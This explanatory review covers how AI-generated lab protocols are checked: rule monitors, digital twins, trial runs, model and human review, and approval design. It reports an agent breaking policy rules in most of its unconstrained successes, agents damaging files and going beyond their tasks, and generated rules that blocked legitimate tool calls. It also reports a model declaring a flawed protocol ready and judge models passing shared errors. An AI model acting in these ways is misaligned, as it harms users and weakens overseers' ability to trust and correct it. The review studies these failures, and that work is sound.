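In the last row, the agent obeyed every rule and still failed at more than four-fifths of the tasks. Without any safeguards, Opus completed 30.2% of them, although it broke a rule in most of those cases. The constraints may have kept the agent from completing some of these tasks, whereas it completed more airline and retail tasks with them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) suggests that blocking can help because a forbidden database change may make the task impossible to finish. Four hand-written rules in that study raised GPT-4o mini's success on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, according to *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026).

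Soteria's 100% is measured against the same rules that its monitor enforces, so it partly follows from the design. A model drafted these rules from the written policy, and people spent a few hours on each set of tasks checking them. While auditing the results, they later corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones, so the rules themselves can be the weak point.

Yu and colleagues tested rules that a language model had generated from written airline and retail policies. Simple checks against the list of available tools found structural defects in 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules. In one case, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two needed to log in. After repairs and rejections, the remaining rules reduced the share of data-changing commands that violated the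 policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer.

A rule can also be well formed and still forbid legitimate work. To find such rules, Yu and colleagues replayed recorded runs of an unrestricted agent and counted the commands each rule would have blocked in the successful runs. During development, they found one rule that would have blocked 95.9% of the calls it governed in those runs. A laboratory could run the same check on protocols that have worked at the bench.

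Replaying good runs finds rules that are too strict, but not rules that are missing. To find missing rules, *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends mutation tests, in which developers deliberately introduce faults and see whether the rules catch them. The 2,000 defective protocols made for LabCompiler would suit this purpose. A rule engine that checks only instrument limits would probably miss many of them, such as the incubation at 4°C instead of 37°C.

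## Simulation and trial runs

Running the whole protocol, in software or in the laboratory, can expose mistakes that no written rule covers. It makes sense to start with the least expensive check and move on only when the protocol passes, so that a misspelled command doesn't ruin a dish of cells. The table shows the usual order, with the medium change as the example.

| Check, from cheap to costly | Faults it can reveal | A fault it would miss |
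|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Misspelled commands, missing brackets | The code removes 3 ml from a dish that contains 2 ml |
| Manufacturer's simulator | Volumes outside the pipette's range, two plates in one position, unsuitable containers | The incubator is still closed when the robot arm arrives with the dish |
| Digital twin of the laboratory | Collisions, missing dishes, positions out of reach | Medium clings to the pipette tip, so the dish gets too little |
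| Run with dye and water | Wrong volumes, poor mixing, liquid carried over between steps | The bottle contains the wrong medium |
| Small real experiment | Dead cells, failed reactions | Damage that appears after weeks, or in one run out of fifty |

The boundaries vary. Some digital twins track only movements, for example, while others also keep account of volumes.

### Syntax and manufacturers' software

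ProtoPilot, the protocol-writing system from Jiang and colleagues, puts its device code through three checks, and a task passes only if its code passes all of them. The first checks that the Python syntax is valid. The second compares the values in the code with the standard operating procedure. In the third, the manufacturer's software exports the code for the robot. The export fails if two items occupy one position, a volume is out of range or a container doesn't fit.

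In July 2026, ProtoPilot passed 96.6% of 294 tasks on a pipetting robot called AlphaTool. Grok-4.3, the best of 11 general-purpose models, passed 35.0%. The table gives a separate score out of 100 for how faithfully the code followed the protocol. LabScript-AI is a specialised system for writing robot scripts.

| System | Passed all three checks | Fidelity to the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPilot | 96.6% | 94.1 |
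| LabScript-AI | 64.6% | 97.7 |
| Grok-4.3 | 35.0% | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 97.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 98.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.5% | 97.9 |

Most of the general models' code described the right experiment, but the robot could not use it. ProtoPilot's code was slightly less faithful than code from several systems it beat, so it led because its code was more often usable. Part of that lead probably comes from its stored knowledge of the robot's programming interface. General models passed up to 80% of the basic tasks but less than 21% of the complex ones.

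ProtoPilot's advantage carried over to other robots. On each of four makes, it passed between 85.3% and 91.2% of 34 tasks, while LabScript-AI passed between 8.8% and 55.9%. On the Opentrons OT-2, a common pipetting robot, ProtoPilot passed 88.2%, compared with 32.4% for OpenTrons-AI, which is built only for that robot.

### Why LabCompiler's lower figures are not a worse result

LabCompiler, from Li and colleagues, produced code that passed the device's checks for 63.3% of the units of work meant for machines, and its code scored 53.8 for fidelity. Both figures are much lower than ProtoPilot's, but the two tests measure different things. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tested without either system, passed 18.0% of ProtoPilot's tasks and about 29% of LabCompiler's machine units. Its fidelity score was 97.2 on ProtoPilot's test and about 26 on LabCompiler's.

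Much of the difference comes from what the tests count. ProtoPilot is scored on complete tasks for a robot chosen in advance, whereas LabCompiler is scored on single units of work and must first assign each one to one of 45 devices or a human operator. If it assigns a person a unit that should go to a machine, that unit scores zero for both executability and fidelity, so a cautious choice lowers the score as much as broken code does.

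The strictness of the checks also varies. ProtoPilot's code has to pass one manufacturer's export software. LabCompiler uses simulators for 37 of its devices, but for the other eight, including the centrifuges, it only checks commands against a list of permitted commands and values.

The pass rate for individual machine units doesn't give the pass rate for whole protocols. LabCompiler's 100 test protocols average 3.76 machine units. If every unit had an independent 63.3% chance of passing, only about 18% of average-sized protocols would pass completely (0.633^3.76). Failures probably cluster in the harder protocols, so the real share is likely higher, but the published averages aren't enough to calculate it.

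Li and colleagues raised executability from 49.5% to 59.6% on 50 of the protocols by grouping related actions, such as adding a liquid and then mixing it, before choosing a device.

### A digital twin of the whole laboratory

A manufacturer's simulator usually covers one machine, but many faults occur when a plate moves between machines. *PRISM* describes a system of the same name from Argonne National Laboratory that tests the whole sequence. Four agents first write a plan. One searches the web for a procedure, such as a reagent maker's instructions. The second turns it into steps with exact wells and volumes, the third looks for mistakes, and the fourth corrects them.

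A model then translates the plan into commands for the laboratory's control software. The software checks that each machine exists and can perform the requested action, then runs the commands in the digital twin.

To build the twin, the researchers took 3D models of the machines, added joints and solid surfaces, and arranged them to match the real room. The control software operates the simulated machines just as it does the real ones. A run stops if there is an unexpected collision, a plate is missing or a position is out of reach. The language model then gets a plain-English description of the error and revises the protocol, and this repeats until a run finishes without errors.

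The main test was a PCR protocol with 18 machine commands. Five of the six models tried to put a plate into a closed thermocycler, the machine that heats and cools the samples, and later into a closed plate reader. The table shows how closely each model's first draft matched the correct sequence, where 1 is a perfect match, and the number of simulation runs up to and including the first clean one.

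| Model | Agreement of first draft | Simulation runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.94 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.82 | 3 |

Opus's draft scored 0.94 but lacked two commands, and either omission would have sent a plate into a closed machine. After one error message, Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected the same mistake everywhere in the protocol. Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the reported case, so their next runs failed at the next closed machine. All six models date from 2025, so their run counts are weak evidence about current models.

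Flash-Lite's protocol passed the simulation despite a serious fault. It lacked a step to remove the film that seals the plate, which has to come off before the plate reader can measure the samples correctly. The twin reported no error because the robots could make every movement with the film in place. A researcher noticed the omission, and the model then added the step.

The researchers also tested whether a model could find such faults without the twin. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan that left two plates in the plate reader at once. When told to review its work, the model noticed the conflict and moved one plate. This blocked another transfer, which the model also fixed. It then declared the protocol ready, but the protocol still put plates into closed machines and turned some the wrong way round. The test covered only one model and one plan, but it shows that a review can fix a difficult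 problem and still miss simple ones.

The paper's comparison of written plans is weaker evidence. For PCR, the reference was a biologist-approved plan that GPT-5 had written in the four-agent system with detailed instructions. GPT-5's perfect score in that setting was therefore automatic, and other models could lose points for valid plans that differed from the reference. When a single agent worked from a general goal, GPT-5 scored 0.67, the same as three of the other four models.

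In *PRISM*, a single agent did better than four agents sharing the planning in five of eight comparisons, worse in two, and the same in one. These scores don't support the paper's conclusion that dividing the planning among four agents made most of the other models more accurate.

### What the twin leaves out

The laboratory ran one of PRISM's PCR protocols on the real machines without human intervention. The wells with the target DNA gave a strong signal, the control wells gave none, and the readings agreed with those from a scientist's manual run. This is good evidence that the protocol works, but one success is not enough to estimate how often protocols that run without errors in simulation also work on real machines.

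A second protocol, for staining cells with fluorescent dyes, was tested only in simulation because the laboratory had no automated plate washer or suitable microscope. All six models passed the simulation at the first attempt, mainly because this protocol required less coordination between machines. They chose different values for "room temperature", from 22 to 25°C. When told to store a sealed plate at 4°C indefinitely, GPT-5 put it in the incubator for 24 hours and added a note to adjust the time. The other models left the plate out of the incubator and added a note for the researcher to arrange storage. The twin accepted all of these choices because it does not simulate what happens to the cells.

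It does not simulate liquids either, so it can't detect a partly filled well, an air bubble or contamination from a reused tip. *AEGIS* (2026) points out that PRISM's twin covers the pipetting robot's movement but not the liquid inside the tip, and that its checking ends when the real run begins. *AEGIS* proposes monitoring during the run and rules for particular kinds of experiment. For example, a rule that a plate must be unsealed before reading would have caught Flash-Lite's omission.

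A twin also has to match the laboratory as it is now. If someone moves the plate reader, a protocol that passed in simulation may cause a collision in the laboratory. PRISM's researchers measured the room and the robots' joints themselves. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) describes an agent that builds the models, compares them with reference images and updates the twin from observations of the real equipment. This could reduce the work of maintaining twins, but an agent that misjudges a distance would then use the wrong distance both to write its protocols and to test them.

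### Trial runs with dye and water

A run with coloured water can test the liquid handling without risking cells or expensive reagents. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, used such runs to test VERID, a digital twin from Google. VERID records the volume in every well, the remaining pipette tips and the position of every lid, and keeps this record from one part of an experiment to the next. Before the robot moves, the system runs the next block of commands on a copy of the record, skipping waiting times, so it can reject a transfer from an empty well, which PRISM's twin can't do. VERID does not simulate how liquids flow.

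In October 2026, Delley and colleagues reported three case studies with a preview version of Gemini 4 Argon. In the first, the agent had to dilute four dyes in 11 steps, halving the concentration each time. The real run diluted three of the dyes by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 per step, and the blue dye by 1.6 to 1.8. Such errors multiply with each step, so at a factor of 1.45 per step, the last well would be about 34 times too concentrated ((2/1.45)^11).

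The agent noticed the discrepancy and suspected poor mixing. A human operator found the full explanation in a video taken from the side. The robot was pipetting at the very bottom of each well, where dense dye had settled, so each transfer carried forward nearly 70% of the dye instead of 50%. Some tips were also pressing against the bottom, which partly blocked them.

The agent then raised the tips by 1.5 mm and had the robot mix each well from bottom to top. The dilution factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99. That is much better, but at 1.95 per step the last well would still be about 1.3 times too concentrated.

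The second case study shows how fixing a fault found in simulation can cause another in the real run. The agent planned to mix dye by lowering eight pipette tips into a trough. VERID rejected the plan because the tips span 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the agent mixed with seven tips. In the real run, the eighth tip appeared to deliver 28% to 47% less dye than the others.

The eighth channel appeared to deliver too little, but its tip had stayed dry during mixing and was delivering the right amount. Mixing had left dye on the inner walls of the other seven tips, which added about 4.9 µl to a 12 µl transfer. The agent established this with two tests. It first repeated the transfer with eight dry tips, and all eight delivered nearly the same amount. It then left the first tip out of the mixing instead of the eighth, and the apparent shortage moved to the first. Repeating the original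 run would only have made a fault in the eighth channel look more certain, because the other seven tips would have agreed every time.

Both runs also stopped partway because of equipment or communication faults. The agent resumed from the recorded state, so it didn't have to repeat all the pipetting.

The third case study tested whether an agent could learn from real runs. It had to identify mixtures of two dyes using a camera, one plate and a limited number of tips. In one challenge, an agent finished with an error score of 307, where lower is better. It wrote down what it had learned, such as which volumes were too small to pipette accurately and which colours were too strong for the camera. An agent with these notes scored 58 in the next challenge.

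Delley and colleagues describe this as a more than fivefold improvement, but the two challenges used different mixtures. In an earlier challenge, an agent with no notes scored 85, so the score of 307 may have been unusually poor. When agents had to plan all their measurements in one round, they scored slightly worse with notes (162) than without (142). The case study shows that an agent can extract sensible handling rules from real runs, but it is weak evidence that storing those rules improves later results.

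### Small real experiments

A trial run with dye can't show whether cells will survive or reagents will react, so the last check has to use the real materials. Jiang and colleagues ran ProtoPilot's protocols in experiments of increasing difficulty, and users confirmed the plans for the more complex ones before the robots started. In the first, simple tasks, bacteria grew in all 96 wells of a plate, while the blank wells stayed clear. The robot also made eight series of tenfold dilutions with 12 steps each. The readings fell in the right order, but they were close to the blank value after the first step or two, so they could not have revealed an error in the later steps.

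ProtoPilot then planned how to build two plasmids, each carrying a gene for a light-producing protein. All three attempts at each plasmid yielded at least one clone (a colony grown from a single cell) with the correct DNA sequence. The system also designed 16 variants of the two genes. Sequencing confirmed 15, and the other failed at the copying step.

The hardest experiment was to assemble four DNA fragments of about 700 to 800 letters from short synthetic pieces and insert them into bacteria. The assembly worked, but two later steps failed at first. In one of them, the laboratory copied the plasmid meant to carry the fragments and got an unwanted second product. ProtoPilot redesigned the primers, the short pieces of DNA that determine where copying starts, and the second attempt gave a single clean product.

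The other failure came when the laboratory put the DNA into bacteria and spread them on plates containing the antibiotic ampicillin, which should kill any bacteria without the plasmid. Colonies appeared on the control plate, where nothing should have grown, and the other plates were too overgrown to pick out single colonies. ProtoPilot concluded that the ampicillin had lost its strength and that the plates had received too much liquid. With fresh plates and a smaller volume, the control plate stayed empty and the others produced separate colonies. A twin that tracks movements and volumes would have caught neither failure, since ampicillin's volume doesn't change when it loses strength.

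Real experiments also need more than one kind of check. In a quick test of fragment length, 93 of 96 colonies passed. The laboratory then sequenced 48 of these, and only 29 (60%) had the correct DNA. Those were enough to obtain all four fragments, but a laboratory that relied on the quick test alone would often have continued with faulty DNA.

The successful repair is also hard to turn into a reusable procedure because ProtoPilot changed the plates and the volume together, so the result doesn't show whether both changes were necessary. Growth on the control plate suggests a problem with the ampicillin, but the smaller volume may have helped to separate the colonies. If the system stored both changes as a general rule, later experiments might use too little liquid and produce too few colonies. Before the rule enters the library, another run with fresh plates and the original volume would help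 to show whether the smaller volume was needed.

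## Review by other models and by people

Rules and simulators test whether a laboratory can carry out a protocol. A scientist or another model can also judge whether it is the right protocol. For example, a complete change of medium passes every check on volume and position, but a reviewer who knows the aim would accept it for the stem cells and reject it for the retinal tissue. After day 26, the retinal tissue needs half its old medium left in place at each change.

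A reviewer can also notice when a protocol lacks a necessary step. In the drug tests that Qiu and colleagues ran alongside BioMARS 2.0, researchers dissolved some of the drugs in the solvent DMSO but did not test DMSO alone as a control. A change in the tissue could therefore have come from the DMSO instead of the drug. Every step the researchers carried out was valid, so a rule engine would not have rejected the protocol. Similarly, a program can confirm that a quotation appears in an article, but a reviewer has to understand it to judge whether it supports the step.

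A laboratory can often turn a reviewer's finding into a rule, such as requiring a solvent control in every drug test. Review is most useful for catching mistakes that no rule covers yet.

### LabCompiler's repair loop

LabCompiler, from Li and colleagues, reviews each protocol before converting it into graphs and device code. This stage, the "protocol firewall", works as a loop:

1. A model marks suspicious passages and proposes a corrected version with as few changes as possible.
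2. The system compares this version with the original. The diagnosed defect must be gone, the valid content must still be there, and the steps must agree with one another.
3. If the comparison fails, the model gets the original, its latest version and the objections, and tries again.
4. After 12 rounds without success, the system marks the protocol as unresolved and keeps it out of automatic execution.

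In the paper's notation, P is the original protocol, P(t) the version after round t and E(t) the list of objections to it. R is the repair and V the comparison:

P(t+1) = R(P, P(t), E(t))

E(t+1) = V(P, P(t+1))

The original appears in both lines, so the system never compares a version only with the one before it. This should prevent the gradual loss of content that occurred when models repeatedly rewrote skills with nothing to compare them to.

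Ordinary software does some of the checking, and the model cannot override the results. Other checks depend on the model's judgment, such as whether the context justifies filling in a missing value. If it doesn't, the system must leave the value blank and refer the question to a person. If the protocol is unusable without the value, the process stops. Otherwise, planning continues with the question still visible. This is safer than trying values until a compiler accepts one.

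The system records the problem, the evidence and the correction for every accepted change, so a scientist can review the changes without rereading the whole protocol. A protocol that passes is marked "verified", but Li and colleagues state that this internal label does not prove the protocol is scientifically correct.

### Finding an error and repairing it

Li and colleagues tested the firewall on the 2,000 altered protocols and the 259 protocols from iGEM teams that contained natural errors. A system had to name which of the four kinds of defect a protocol contained and return a corrected version. Two language models scored each repair 2 if it fully resolved the defect, 1 if it was partly right, and 0 if the defect remained or the repair introduced a serious new error. The table gives the results from October 2026, with repair scores rescaled to 100.

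| System | Altered: kind identified | Altered: repair | Natural: kind identified | Natural: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 50.8% | 35.9 | 43.6% | 39.5 |
| LabCompiler, no memory | 66.9% | 46.9 | 54.4% | 45.8 |
| LabCompiler with memory | 77.6% | 54.0 | 76.8% | 55.5 |

LabCompiler runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the second row shows what the firewall adds to that model. Part of the gain comes from repeating the comparison. In a separate test on 400 protocols, a single pass scored 40.9 for repair and the full loop scored 47.0. The loop added 10.4 points for inconsistencies between distant steps but only 1.7 for deleted steps, probably because it can compare two inconsistent passages but has nothing to compare when a step is missing.

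A stronger model can do about as well without the firewall. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 46.8 for repair on the altered protocols, nearly the same as LabCompiler without its memory.

The memory comes from 400 other altered protocols. LabCompiler tried to repair each one, compared its attempt with the correct version and stored a general lesson about what the error looks like, when the pattern applies and how to correct it. The researchers froze the memory before testing and kept all versions of any one protocol on the same side of the split. The memory helped even more with natural errors, adding 22.4 points for identification and 9.7 for repair, so much of what it contains seems to be general rather than specific to the way the researchers made the artificial errors. However, experts had selected natural errors that fit the same four kinds, which makes the transfer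 easier.

With the memory, the results for each kind of defect in the altered protocols were:

| Defect | Kind identified | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted critical step | 93.8% | 44.4 |
| Replaced parameter or reagent | 85.6% | 63.9 |
| Inconsistency between distant steps | 66.8% | 72.4 |
| Ambiguous operation or quantity | 64.2% | 35.3 |

The system recognised nearly all the deleted steps but often failed to restore them. Its repairs averaged 44.4 out of 100, so at most 44.4% of them can have earned full marks. A reviewer can notice that the quenching step is missing by seeing that nothing stops the labelling reaction. Restoring the step also requires the reagent, its concentration and the waiting time, which were deleted with it. Similarly, a reviewer cannot tell from "an appropriate amount of buffer" that the author meant 500 µl.

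An unresolved defect earns no points, so a system that leaves one for a person to fix presumably scores no better than one that guesses wrongly. For deleted steps and vague quantities, the results therefore support using the firewall to show a scientist where to look, but not to fill the gap on its own.

The benchmark also doesn't measure how often the system would "repair" a sound protocol, because every test protocol contained a defect. In a library where most protocols are sound, such false alarms could matter as much as they do for malware scanners.

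Multiple-choice tests make protocol review look easier than it is. On 108 LAB-Bench questions about protocol problems, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 83% correctly, LabCompiler 86% and people 79%. On the altered protocols, which offered no answers to choose from, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the kind of defect 62% of the time and scored 43 for repair.

### A second model as reviewer

Many systems have one model check another's work, in the hope that the reviewer will catch errors the writer misses. Choi and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with their system for translating ELISA protocols into robot commands. Seven models translated 30 protocols, and Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reviewed the translations in separate runs. The reviewer saw the original protocol, the structured version and the device commands, and looked for wrong values and missing or misordered steps. If it rejected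 a translation, the translator got a description of each error and tried again, with up to three attempts in total.

Only Claude's reviews helped. The table shows the translators' accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Translator | Before review | After review by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.998 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.931 | about 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick | about 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
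| Llama 3.3 70B | about 0.2 | 0.35 to 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.069 | about 0.13 |

Reviews by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick left accuracy almost unchanged, even when the translations came from another company's model, so using a different model as the reviewer is not enough. Choi and colleagues conclude that the reviewer's ability to criticise matters most. They also argue that a different model avoids repeating the writer's errors, but the experiment can't show this. Claude never reviewed its own translations, and the two models that did review their own did no better when reviewing another model's.

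According to Choi and colleagues, the two unhelpful reviewers approved translations too readily. This can't be the whole explanation, because most translations that these reviewers rejected at first failed all three attempts, so their feedback didn't help the translator correct the faults. A useful reviewer has to find a fault and describe it well enough for someone to fix it.

Even the good reviewer seems to have let many errors through. With Claude reviewing, about 40% of GPT-4.1 nano's translations eventually passed, although the average accuracy across its translations was only about 0.13. If that average covers all 30 protocols, the approved translations can't have averaged more than about 0.33 (0.13 / 0.4), even if every rejected one scored zero.

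### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one collection, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

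Newer studies also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

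None of these studies used laboratory protocols. Forecasters can all miss an unexpected event, and multiple-choice questions can include a tempting wrong option. Protocols can also have tempting wrong answers. For example, most mammalian cells grow at 37°C, so a model that hasn't learned the right temperature for insect cells, about 27°C, could easily guess 37°C, and its reviewer could make the same mistake.

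Shared errors can greatly weaken a second opinion. Suppose the writer and the reviewer each get 10% of values wrong, and two wrong answers match a third of the time. If their errors are independent, the reviewer repeats about one in 30 of the writer's wrong values (0.1 × 1/3). Now suppose the reviewer is wrong in half of the cases where the writer is, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, as in the study by Kim and colleagues. The reviewer then repeats three in ten of the writer's wrong values (0.5 × 0.6), nine times as many.

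Kim and colleagues also found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The judges underrated more accurate models, so a reviewer weaker than the writer may object to correct steps.

Disagreement between models can be more useful to a library than agreement, because when two models give different volumes, a scientist knows which line to check. The same volume from both is only weak evidence that it is correct, so a scientist still has to check it against the article or at the bench. Voting discards the information about where models disagree, and in the legal test it also did worse than the best model alone.

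### How well automated scores match experts

Researchers often compare systems using a model's scores in place of expert judgment. Jiang and colleagues tested this substitution for ProtoPilot against the blind rankings described earlier, in which three scientists compared seven systems on 34 requests. The team averaged 1/rank for each system, so a first place counted 1 and a second place ½, and compared the resulting order with the order by automated score. The rank correlation was 0.929 (p = 0.003).

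This correlation comes from the formula

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. For seven systems, 0.929 means that Σd² = 4. If there were no ties, the two orders are identical except that two pairs of neighbours have changed places.

This agreement is close, but it is based on only seven systems. By a rough calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.99. The result supports using the automated score to tell a much better system from a much worse one. An admission check is harder because it must tell a sound protocol from a faulty one by the same system, and a correlation between system averages does not show whether the score can do this.

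The experts also agreed with one another only moderately. Kendall's W was 0.495, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and random rankings by three experts would give about 0.33. A W of 0.495 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.24 between two experts' rankings of the same outputs ((3 × 0.495 − 1) / 2). Averaging over 34 requests removes much of this noise, but a laboratory that asks one expert about one protocol doesn't get that benefit.

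One scientist ranked ProtoPilot first far less often than the other two. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to differences in strictness, but a strict judge still has to rank some system first. It seems more likely that the scientists valued different things in a protocol. A laboratory can reduce such disagreement by asking reviewers specific questions, such as whether every drug has a solvent control, instead of which protocol is better.

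LabCompiler's experts rescored outputs without seeing the models' scores, and the averages nearly matched. Averages can match even when individual scores differ, for example if the models scored some repairs too high and equally many too low. For BioMARS 2.0, the experts confirmed scores that software had helped to produce. Someone who has already seen a suggested score may be inclined to accept it, so their confirmation is weaker evidence that the scores are right than blind rescoring would be.

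### BioMARS's rule-based critic and required approval

BioMARS 2.0 divides the review between software and a person. The software, called Critic, compares the text with the plan in the rule-based check described earlier. It also looks for steps in the wrong experimental branch or at the wrong time point, and for citations that don't match the plan. Its report lists the result of each check, the problems and the warnings. The system also records changes to a value, a unit or the meaning of a step separately from style changes, and checks them against the source.

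Critic can't determine whether the article suits the experiment or whether the plan left something out. A person must judge both and approve every protocol before the laboratory uses it. Each step links to its source sentences, so the reviewer can check a doubtful value without searching the article. ProtoPilot can pause to ask whether the materials are available and whether the instruments can do the work, but it can also run without asking.

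The BioMARS evaluation measured the quality of the protocols before approval, so it doesn't show how many faults approval caught. Requiring approval is sensible, but its benefit is unknown.

### What to show the person who approves

A person needs enough information and time to approve a protocol responsibly, and many approval requests provide neither. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most requests in current agent products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. The paper analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that uninformative requests contributed to 31 of them.

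*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain description of the action, a signal of whether it can be undone, the reasons for it, and a choice to approve, reject or modify. If nobody answers, the agent should wait. For a laboratory protocol, it would also help to show where each value came from and what has changed. Here are two invented requests for the medium change:

```
Approve remove_liquid(dish R23, 1 ml)?

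CHANGE MEDIUM in dishes R23 to R26, every other day for 30 days
Medium:   LIF + 2i        Source: article, culture section
Replace:  1 ml of 2 ml    Source: NONE (stored rule)
Changed since last approval: amount replaced, 2 ml -> 1 ml
Can be undone: no
Approve / Reject / Edit   (No answer: the robot waits)
```

The first request gives a scientist no reason to object. The second draws attention to the one value that no source supports.

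*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Emptying bleach into a waste bottle is routine, but it is hazardous if an earlier step put acid there. The request therefore has to include what is already in the bottle, or the reviewer has to see the whole plan.

### When to ask, and how often

People who get too many requests stop reading them, so asking about everything may not be the safest policy. In the reports of damaged files, 80 of the 290 cases involved users who had switched on automatic approval, some of them because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An agent that treats each approval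 as a sign of trust may therefore start asking less often when its users have only become careless.

Metere (2026) argues in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* that a person who has to approve every irreversible action will end up approving all of them without thought. The paper proposes checking each skill before use and letting the result determine when the agent must ask for approval. An action counts as irreversible if the software can't restore the earlier state by itself, as with sending an email or discarding a culture.

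| Level of the skill | What someone has established | When the agent must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Before every irreversible action |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer vouches that the skill stays within its stated permissions | Before irreversible actions outside those permissions |
| Tested | The skill has also passed trials with agents that try to cause damage | As above; the software also compares its log with what actually changed |
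| Formal | A computer-checked proof covers the skill's behaviour | As for a tested skill |

The level applies only to the exact version that someone checked, and the agent can't raise it while working. Metere regards the formal level as a future goal.

At the tested level, the comparison requires every change to match an approved action in the log, and every approved action to match a change. In 27,000 simulated runs, this check caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms. The result mostly follows from the design, because the faults were of kinds the check is built to catch. The check compares the action and its target but not the content, as Metere acknowledges, so a robot that put the wrong medium into the right dish would pass.

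A user study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), supports part of Metere's claim about careless approval, which Metere argues for but does not measure. Some participants wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do, what it couldn't and when it had to ask. Their agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, and the participants had approved 133 of them (90%) when asked. These participants saw fewer requests about such actions than people using the other designs, yet approved more of them. Reducing the number of requests is therefore not enough by itself.

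*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the main alternative to human review in commercial agents is an automatic reviewer over which users may have little or no control. A model used as a reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may be wrong about the same things as the agent.

A procedure library lets scientists use their time better. The four dishes from the earlier example need 60 medium changes in a month, at three calls each, so approving every call would mean 180 requests. With an hour for review, a scientist could spend 20 seconds on each request or the whole hour on the procedure before it enters the library. Approving the procedure is a much more important decision than approving a single call, because a careless approval would affect all 60 changes.

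After that, the system should ask again only when something is new: a value without a source, a number changed by an automatic repair, an unfamiliar kind of sample, or a step that could destroy material the laboratory can't replace. To check whether reviewers still read the requests, the laboratory can occasionally add a protocol with a known fault. If a scientist approves a test protocol that lacks its quenching step, the laboratory should look at the number of requests and the design of the review screen before blaming the scientist.

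## Maintaining the library: records, repair and removal

An approved procedure can become outdated even though its text stays the same. A software company may rename a command, a journal may correct an article, or the laboratory may replace its pipetting robot. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, finds that most skill libraries don't retest stored procedures before using them.

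### Finding procedures that have gone stale

In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 49 software skills and found that 22 (45%) relied on something that had since changed, such as a package version or a web address. Checking every version and address that a skill mentions would flag many that don't matter. An outdated version number can stop a skill from working if it appears in an installation command, but not if it appears in a comment.

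SkillGuard therefore has a model label each mention as operational or incidental, and checks only the operational ones. It raised no alarms in 599 test cases where nothing important had changed. A simpler program that checked every mention had a false-alarm rate of 40%.

SkillGuard flagged 14 of the 49 skills. Twelve were among the 22 originally counted as stale, and a later review found that the other two were stale as well. A flag is therefore worth acting on, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that a skill is current, since 10 of the 35 unflagged skills (29%) were stale.

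Stale skills are much easier to repair when the model knows exactly what has changed. When a model was told only that a skill was stale, it repaired 10% of cases in one attempt. The rate rose to 60% with a plain description of the change, and to 78% with SkillGuard's record of which assumption had failed and where it appeared in the text. The difference between 60% and 78% could be due to chance. A repair counted as successful if the new value had replaced the old one, which doesn't prove that the skill works. Changes to login methods were the hardest to repair, and all three attempts failed.

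A series of repairs can damage a skill, as can the repeated rewriting described earlier. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, with some rules about specific cells such as P6:Q6. In another case, a fix for a new failure weakened a method for calculating bonuses that had worked before. A repaired skill should therefore go through its old tests again, as well as the one it failed.

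### Library drift

A procedure can become less useful even when nothing it relies on has changed, because each new entry is another that the search could return instead. In a controlled test that Li cites, an agent picked the right skill at least 96% of the time from a library of 16 or 32 skills, but 92% of the time with 64 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. *SkillFlow* found that the strongest libraries usually had one or a few skills that the agent kept revising, while weaker ones split into many narrow skills.

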